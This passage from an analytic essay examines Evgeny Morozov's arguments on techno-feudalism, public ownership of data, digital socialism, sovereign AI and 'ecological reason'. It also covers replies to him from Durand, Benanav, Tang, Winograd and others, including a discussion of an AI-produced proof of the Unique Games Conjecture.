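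Durand replied in *Scouting capital's frontiers* (2022). He accepted that the platforms invest, but argued that because a platform improves as more people use it, a company that spends enough can reach a size that smaller rivals cannot match. Its charges then resemble a road toll more than the price of a product. He conceded that such positions can collapse, as MySpace's did when Facebook grew, and that whether capitalism has already turned into something else "remains empirically uncertain".

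Morozov restated his case in *Le Monde diplomatique* in August 2025. According to Durand's *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?* (2025), he pointed to the $320 billion that Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon planned to spend on AI infrastructure that year, and to their price wars. He compared cloud services to the industrial equipment that Siemens sells. He also warned that attacking feudalism makes ordinary capitalism look better than it is.

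Durand answered that feudal lords competed too, by building expensive fortifications. He thought Morozov should look at the whole economy. Net private investment in Europe and the United States collapsed after 2008 and had not recovered, and productivity growth had been slowing since the 1990s. In his view, the platforms' charges leave other businesses with less to invest.

Durand's own 2022 article shows investment falling since the 1970s, long before there were any platforms, which is awkward for this argument. He also grants that finance, inequality and government policy matter.

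Durand and Morozov also disagree about the state. Durand thinks that American technology companies are taking over public functions, for instance through contracts that give Palantir, a data-analysis company, a role in combining government records. Morozov thinks the US government built up these companies and still benefits greatly from them. The ban on Anthropic in February 2026 suggests that the government can still discipline an AI company.

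### Who earns what when a company rents a model

Suppose an insurer pays an AI company per token to use a model that reads insurance claims. The AI company's income could be profit on something it produces, rent for access to something it controls, or a return on data it took from other people.

Much of the payment covers costs. Each answer uses chips and electricity, and the seller must keep training new models or lose its customers. Early in 2026, Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, and Alphabet forecast at least $175 billion. Not all of this was for AI, but the two companies together planned to spend more than the four companies in Morozov's 2025 figure. Revenue from selling models was much smaller. Anthropic said in February 2026, when it raised $30 billion from investors, that its sales were running at $14 billion a year.

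These figures support Morozov's view, at least for the model itself. Investors are funding production on a huge scale in the hope of later profits, and competition has pushed down the price of a given level of ability. If the insurer can move its claims to another model within a few weeks, the seller has little power to charge a toll.

The answer changes if the seller also stores the insurer's records and runs the software around them. Leaving is then expensive, and any extra the insurer pays to avoid leaving is rent. Durand's theory therefore fits cloud platforms better than it fits models, and it may fit chips best. Nvidia, which designs most of the processors that AI companies use, kept about 70% of its revenue after production costs in the year to January 2026. That margin is partly a reward for good engineering and partly a result of how few alternatives its customers have.

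Data extractivism fits this case poorly. The insurer pays in money, and the leading AI companies generally promise not to train on what business customers send them this way. The companies did train their models on books and websites, mostly without paying, so Morozov's point about Google's free index applies here too. But rival companies took much the same text, and when every seller gets an input free, competition tends to lower the price buyers pay. Writers may still deserve payment, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim over pirated books. But unpaid text does not explain why one AI company earns more than another. The theory works better for free chatbots, whose makers often do train on users' conversations.

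### Public data and Barcelona

Morozov's remedies follow from his view that ownership is the problem. In "Socialize the Data Centres!", a 2015 interview with New Left Review quoted in e-flux's *Facebook turned Evgeny Morozov into a Marxist (sort of)*, he said he had once placed himself in the "pragmatic centre". He no longer believed that regulation could curb the companies' use of data, and il manifesto describes him as proposing, provocatively, to expropriate it. In a 2017 column for *The Guardian*, he suggested putting a country's data into a fund owned by all its citizens. Companies that built services on the data would pay a share of their profits.

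This would change who gets the money, but it would not by itself deal with the other danger he described in 2013, that governments want the same data companies do. His example was an Italian tool that finds tax cheats by comparing people's spending with their declared income. A national data fund would be very useful to the people running such a tool.

*Rethinking the Smart City* (2018), which he wrote with Francesca Bria, then Barcelona's chief technology officer, applied the idea to cities. When a city buys sensors or software, the supplier often keeps the data on how residents travel or use energy, and the city then depends on that supplier for information about itself. Morozov and Bria wanted cities to claim this data in their contracts and treat it as a common resource.

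Barcelona tried some of this under Ada Colau, its mayor from 2015 to 2023. Its contract with Vodafone, its telecommunications supplier, required the company to return data to the city in machine-readable form. The city also planned to spend most of its software budget on open-source programs. It developed Decidim, an open-source platform where residents propose and debate policies, which other cities have since adopted. The contract clause is probably the most useful measure, because any city can copy it without building anything. But it covers only what a city buys, so residents' searches and messages still went to Google and Meta.

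### Planning without prices

Morozov makes his most ambitious proposal in "Digital Socialism?" (New Left Review, 2019), which returns to an old argument among economists. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist economy could not work rationally. Without markets, machines and materials would have no prices, so planners could not tell whether a ton of steel would do more good in a railway or a hospital. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could set prices by trial and error, raising them when goods ran short and lowering them when goods piled up. Friedrich Hayek answered that the relevant knowledge is scattered among millions of people, who often cannot put it into words, and that market prices let them act on it without anyone collecting it.

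Morozov asks whether digital feedback could now do some of this work. Platforms already use searches, ratings and orders to learn what people want, and he thinks the public should own the systems that gather this information. In one model he discusses, by the economist Daniel Saros, producers list their goods in a public catalogue, and consumers register and rank their needs before production begins.

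Ranking matters because a record of what people want does not show what they would give up to get it. Saros's model partly addresses this problem by making consumers choose. It deals less well with Hayek's point about discovery, since people can't register a need for something nobody has invented. Morozov later lost much of his faith in planning mechanisms of this kind.

He applied the idea to AI in *Digital socialism*, a Berlin speech from the same year that Eurozine published. Ten companies were each spending $10 billion or more a year to teach machines much the same skills, such as telling cats from dogs, and he put the waste at around 90%, without giving a source. He proposed developing AI once, as public infrastructure, with high fees for big companies and none for activists or start-ups. The duplication is real, but a single public developer would have had to guess in 2019 which line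 of research would succeed, and the rivalry he called wasteful later brought prices down.

### Sovereign AI and regulation

Governments have since begun to spend public money on AI, though seldom in the way he hoped. In "Sovereignty for Sale" (November 2025), he attacks "sovereign AI" that still depends on American suppliers. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, did much to spread the phrase. He told a Paris audience in 2023 that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI", according to a Stanford HAI policy brief. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) reports that companies now sell "sovereign" data centres, clouds and language models. Quartz gives the example of Indonesia's second-largest telecoms company, whose planned expansion of roughly $5 billion relies on Nvidia chips and American cloud partners.

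Such a project may keep data inside the country, which has some value, but the supplier remains subject to American law. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without France's consent.

In the Berlin speech, Morozov said that people should applaud politicians who propose regulation and then ask what else they plan to do. He would join liberals in breaking up the largest companies, but "breaking up Big Tech to get Small Tech is not the goal". He wants public institutions to own enough AI to decide what it is for, whereas regulation limits what private owners may do with it. Switzerland has gone some way towards this. In September 2025, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model, though they trained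 it on Nvidia chips.

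## What AI could be instead: ecological reason and worldmaking

Switzerland's Apertus has public owners, but it is the same kind of language model that private companies sell. In "The AI We Deserve", the lead essay of a December forum in Boston Review (2024), Morozov had already asked whether computers could serve a different idea of intelligence. He complained that critics of AI fall into two camps, which he calls realists and refuseniks. Realists accept today's AI and want to govern it better, while refuseniks think its military origins have ruined it for good. Both assume that existing AI is the only kind there could have been. Morozov asked what computer scientists might have built if the Cold War had not shaped their field.

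### Office work and found stones

Morozov starts with the General Problem Solver, a program that Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw wrote in 1957 with support from the RAND Corporation, a military think tank. It compared the current state of a problem with the goal, chose a step that would reduce the difference, and repeated this until it reached the goal. The method worked only if someone had stated the goal exactly and the rules stayed fixed. Clerks in companies, ministries and armies worked under similar conditions, and Morozov thinks the resemblance arose because those institutions led the research. He calls them the Efficiency Lobby and says they wanted machines that would automate instrumental reason, the choice of the best means to a fixed goal. Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist, said in 1987 that AI techniques "are to the mind what bureaucracy is to human social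 interaction".

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", recalled that the field would have grown much more slowly if its founders had needed to win over physicists, biologists and psychologists on ordinary funding committees. Military money therefore let AI researchers avoid other scientists' questions, but the funders did not necessarily choose the researchers' ideas. An earlier program by Newell, Simon and Shaw, for example, proved theorems in logic. No ministry needed these proofs, but theorems suited programmers because anyone could check whether the machine had succeeded.

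Morozov takes another model of intelligence from Hans Otto Storm, a radio engineer and novelist who died in 1941. In an essay published in the *Colorado Quarterly* in 1953, Storm contrasted two ways of making things. A designer starts with a goal, such as a building, and picks materials to suit it. Storm called the other way "eolithism", after eoliths, stones that archaeologists once took for very early tools. He imagined a well-fed man strolling across a field of stones with nothing much on his mind. The man notices a stone that might make a spearhead, and only then decides to make a spear. If he botches the point, he can use the stone for something else.

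Morozov calls the wider capacity ecological reason. People who exercise it discover goals while dealing with their surroundings and one another, and what they notice depends on their history and plans.

Morozov's example is an app for learning languages. While using one AI service, he noticed a feature and wondered whether he could connect it to two others. He can't program, so ChatGPT wrote the code. Within an afternoon he had an app that makes up short stories around the words he keeps forgetting and adds audio in a native speaker's voice. It can produce sixty stories in six languages in fifteen minutes. He compares the feature to Storm's stone, and ChatGPT to a workshop where the finder tries out uses for it. He thinks today's AI suits such exploration far better than the rule-bound programs of the 1980s because it has no built-in purpose.

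But all three services charge fees, and the one that turns text into speech costs $99 a month. Morozov also worries that each learner works alone. Many people may be paying to generate nearly the same sentences, and a company that earns money from each request has no reason to help them share. He asks whether he is driving a car where a train would do. In his view, AI gives people some experience of ecological reason but treats them as isolated consumers, and he wants public and cooperative services that would pool what users make.

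The complaint about fees is weaker than the one about isolation, because a public service would also have to pay for chips and electricity. But people can share without new institutions. Language learners have exchanged free flashcards for years through the program Anki, and the $99 fee doesn't stop Morozov from putting his stories online. A public service could go further by looking for a suitable old answer before generating a new one, which a company paid per request has little reason to do.

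### Precedents from Chile and Argentina

Morozov's precedents come from South America in the early 1970s. One is Project Cybersyn, the subject of his podcast *The Santiago Boys*. Factories that Salvador Allende's government had nationalised sent production figures by telex to Santiago, where a program checked them for unusual changes. Workers who had become managers were to study charts in an operations room and discuss what their factory, their industry or the country should do next. Jacobin's *The Cybersyn Revolution* (2015) describes Cybersyn as "a bold technological project tied to a bold political project".

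Cybersyn is an imperfect model of ecological reason. Morozov himself says it was meant to promote instrumental reason, combined with debate about alternatives. The operations room was still a prototype when the army overthrew Allende in September 1973. The telex network proved useful in October 1972, when officials used it to keep supplies moving during a strike by truck owners. Keeping supplies moving was a fixed goal, the kind the General Problem Solver needed.

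Oscar Varsavsky, an Argentine scientist turned activist, is a better example. Modernisation theorists in rich countries used computers to project a single path of development. Varsavsky's "numerical experimentation" began with several styles of society, including "hippie", "authoritarian", "company-centric", "creative" and "people-centric". A model would calculate what each would require and lead to, and citizens would compare the results, argue about which goals to pursue, and choose. Morozov sees the same idea in participatory budgeting, where residents use statistical tools to compare ways of spending public money. But whoever writes such a model decides which requirements it counts, and Morozov describes no public decision that Varsavsky's models changed.

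Morozov also argues that eolithism without politics easily turns into solutionism. His example is Nicholas Negroponte, who cited Storm in a 1970 book and later founded the MIT Media Lab with corporate and Pentagon money. There, Morozov says, playfulness gradually became a selling point for gadgets.

### Objections from the forum

Most of the respondents shared Morozov's dislike of corporate control. In *AI's Walking Dog*, the musician Brian Eno added that making art with AI was like getting "the postcard instead of the holiday", because he learned almost nothing from the process. In *Trust Issues*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders defended problem-solving. They pointed out that learning a language is itself a goal, and that Morozov was using AI to reach it.

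Winograd objected in *Machines of Caring Grace* that Morozov had left out care. He argued that an official who says "I understand, but those are the rules" cannot take the other person's life into account, and that a playful machine would care no more than an efficient one. He also warned that government control of AI might be no better than corporate control, given today's governments, and asked what Morozov's "radical political project" would be today.

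Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, disputed Morozov's history in *The Real Legacy of Cybernetics*. J. C. R. Licklider, an official at ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted computers to work with people instead of replacing them. He used defence money to fund some of the first computer science departments and Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, and to connect them through the network that grew into the internet. In Tang's account, research narrowed later, when opponents of the Vietnam War got Congress to stop the military from funding basic research. ARPA then had to concentrate on weapons, and Licklider foresaw that companies would dominate the networks the government gave up.

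Tang's story cannot explain the General Problem Solver, which predates those restrictions by more than ten years. But it does weaken Morozov's account of the Cold War, because the same military budget funded both the research he dislikes and tools that ordinary people later used for their own purposes.

Brian Merchant, a journalist who has written a history of the Luddites, asked in *Learning from the Luddites* how anyone would get to Morozov's alternative. He thought a movement could begin with refusal. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won a three-year contract that stopped studios from using AI to generate scripts but let writers use it as they saw fit. They gained some control over the technology without first agreeing on what it should become.

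Morozov replied that Storm's walker does have long-term projects and problems to solve, which come from his culture and society and which he reinterprets as he goes. Morozov said care is central to this picture because people's concerns determine what they notice. He wanted a project, perhaps not called AI at all, that would use some of the same technology to make more things meaningful to more people; he was not asking for more playful AI. He dismissed Tang's Japanese example because worker participation there served productivity in hierarchical companies. He proposed a political programme of national and regional plans for noncapitalist development, and admitted that what to do about the United States was "no easy question".

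This deals with Schneier and Sanders's objection and with much of Winograd's point about care. Morozov didn't answer Tang's argument about Licklider or Winograd's warning about governments, which a national plan makes more pressing.

### Originality and the Unique Games proof

Morozov says that ecological reason "resists automation" because of a logical obstacle that better engineering would not remove. He compares automating it to giving a machine a Rorschach test. The machine can learn from people's answers to produce its own, but he thinks its answers would be hollow, because nobody has socialised it in a way that would make an inkblot mean anything to it.

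The mathematics of 2026 provides a test. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot posed in 2002. Khot considered puzzles made of many rules, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one settles the value of the other. He conjectured that it is extremely hard to tell puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which hardly any can. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains that, for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives is therefore as hard as finding the exact solution.

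Fortnow (2026) writes in *OpenAI Math Collection* that an unreleased OpenAI model produced the proof. OpenAI published a version that a computer can check. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, told Aaronson that it read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics". She found much of it unclear, and Aaronson noted that people had so far understood almost none of OpenAI's new proofs.

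The model succeeded where specialists had not, but Khot had posed the problem 24 years earlier. AI's best-known earlier successes in mathematics also answered existing questions, which Quanta Magazine (2026) attributed in August to Paul Erdős, a mathematician who died in 1996.

The proof therefore does not refute Morozov's claim, though it probably narrows it. Once Morozov grants that Storm's walker has ends in view, the walker's special skill is seeing an unexpected use for what he finds. Proving a conjecture that had defeated specialists since 2002 probably takes some of the same skill, though how much will be unclear until people understand the proof. The only abilities unique to people would then be caring whether the conjecture is true and choosing it over thousands of other open questions. Morozov argues that machines lack these abilities because nobody has socialised them. That depends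 on how companies build machines, which they might change, so the obstacle isn't a logical one.

A machine that posed a problem mathematicians thought worth years of work would be a harder test of Morozov's view. He could still say that the mathematicians had supplied the meaning, but then no further result could prove him wrong. His political argument requires only the narrower claim, because even if machines pursue the goals people give them, it remains an open question who should choose those goals.

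### Whether a board can decide what AI is for

A year after the forum, Morozov made the same argument against fellow socialists in *Socialism After AI* (The Ideas Letter, December 2025). He thinks they treat technology as a neutral tool that a better government could simply use for better goals. His main example was Aaron Benanav, a Cornell scholar who had designed a post-capitalist economy in two essays for *New Left Review*.

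In Benanav's scheme, people receive credits to spend on consumption, while firms use separate points and cannot keep surplus points to invest. Investment Boards, which include elected representatives of workers and consumers, decide which large projects to fund. The boards weigh ecology, care, free time and the quality of work alongside efficiency. A publicly funded "Free Sector" lets artists and political movements explore new values.

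Morozov objects that a board needs values to judge AI by, but people form those values while using it. Nobody voted to make chatting with bots part of everyday life. Teachers and pupils learn by working with the tools which uses count as help and which as cheating. He thinks that if a board set measures of fairness and well-being in advance, the resulting AI would still feel "designed over our heads". He compares it to the image generators whose makers tried to hard-code diversity and were mocked.

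Morozov wants socialists to offer "worldmaking", the creation of new abilities, practices and goals, as well as fairer shares of what already exists. Silicon Valley entrepreneurs already say they are building new worlds in which consumers will discover new tastes. Morozov imagines cities, cooperatives and movements running their own AI projects. A city might train a model on public documents and use it in schools and clinics under rules set by residents. Artists and archivists might build a model for endangered languages.

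Benanav replied in The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology* (2026) that money, skilled labour and computing power are scarce, so someone has to choose between such projects. In his scheme, a school can try out existing AI tools without asking a board. But a district might want its own AI application, with the hardware and staff to run it everywhere. If that costs 20 million to 30 million of the 100 million points the education sector can invest each year, other schools will have to go without something.

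He also denied that AI is a special case. Railways and electricity had unclear uses at first. People who have a child or emigrate also end up with different values, but they still have to decide beforehand.

One of Benanav's premises is out of date. He wrote that AI agents, systems meant to plan and carry out complex tasks on their own, "remain undelivered". The evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Most of these were software tasks. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes moving about 535,000 lines of code to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude.

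Benanav's doubts about productivity have held up better. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) reports a study in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Capable agents do not weaken his argument about scarcity, because they give schools, hospitals and companies more reasons to want the same chips and electricity.

In *Automate the C-Suite*, published in The Ideas Letter, Leif Weatherby of New York University thought both men had overlooked how closely the mathematics behind AI is tied to neoliberal economics. Because the mathematics and the economics are both about optimising decisions, he argued that the logical jobs for AI to replace are those of executives and boards. He added that AI companies already carry out the experiments Morozov wants, such as when Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine and Claude ordered a live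 fish.

### Morozov's answer on scarcity

In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board* (2026), Morozov told Weatherby that the heads of AI companies mostly sell stories to investors, and that he doubted a machine could do this. Replying to Benanav, he recalled that when he wrote "Digital Socialism?" in 2019, he still hoped better planning mechanisms could beat the market, but that he had given up this hope by 2020. He said he eventually solved many of the puzzles in that article, but the solutions mattered less than he had expected.

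Morozov now thinks the market's cleverer defenders no longer defend it on grounds of efficiency. In 1991 the economists James Buchanan and Viktor Vanberg wrote that the market economy "neither maximizes nor minimizes anything". They valued it because it lets people try new things and find out what they want. Morozov says people experience this when they use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to turn an idea into a working program. Benanav explains how his boards would reach decisions, but not why anyone would fight to live under them. Morozov suspects that most people would rather colonise Mars than hold meetings about which lights to turn off.

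That is a fair challenge to Benanav, who writes much more in his rebuttal about procedure than about how to win people over, but it does not answer his question about resources. Morozov replies that history determines what counts as scarce, and that creating a new world can sometimes make a dilemma disappear. This does happen. The cost of a given level of AI ability has fallen so quickly that the school district might pay far less if it waited two years. But the cost fell partly because investors put huge sums into chips and research instead of other things, and the district still has to decide how to spend this year's budget.

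Morozov's own proposal, which calls for experiments "at scale, with real resources", also requires somebody to decide which city gets the computing power and when to stop funding a failed experiment. He would judge an AI system by whether it expands what people can do, and a board could use the same test.

A board could act on Morozov's point about values by reserving part of its budget for projects that need no justification in advance. Benanav's Free Sector does roughly this for artists and movements, and opening it to schools and factories would partly answer Morozov's complaint that it keeps experiments away from ordinary production. Someone would still have to decide the size of the reserve. Morozov admits that Benanav wanted blueprints and got a "mood board", so Benanav's objection stands on the question of who should allocate money and computing power.
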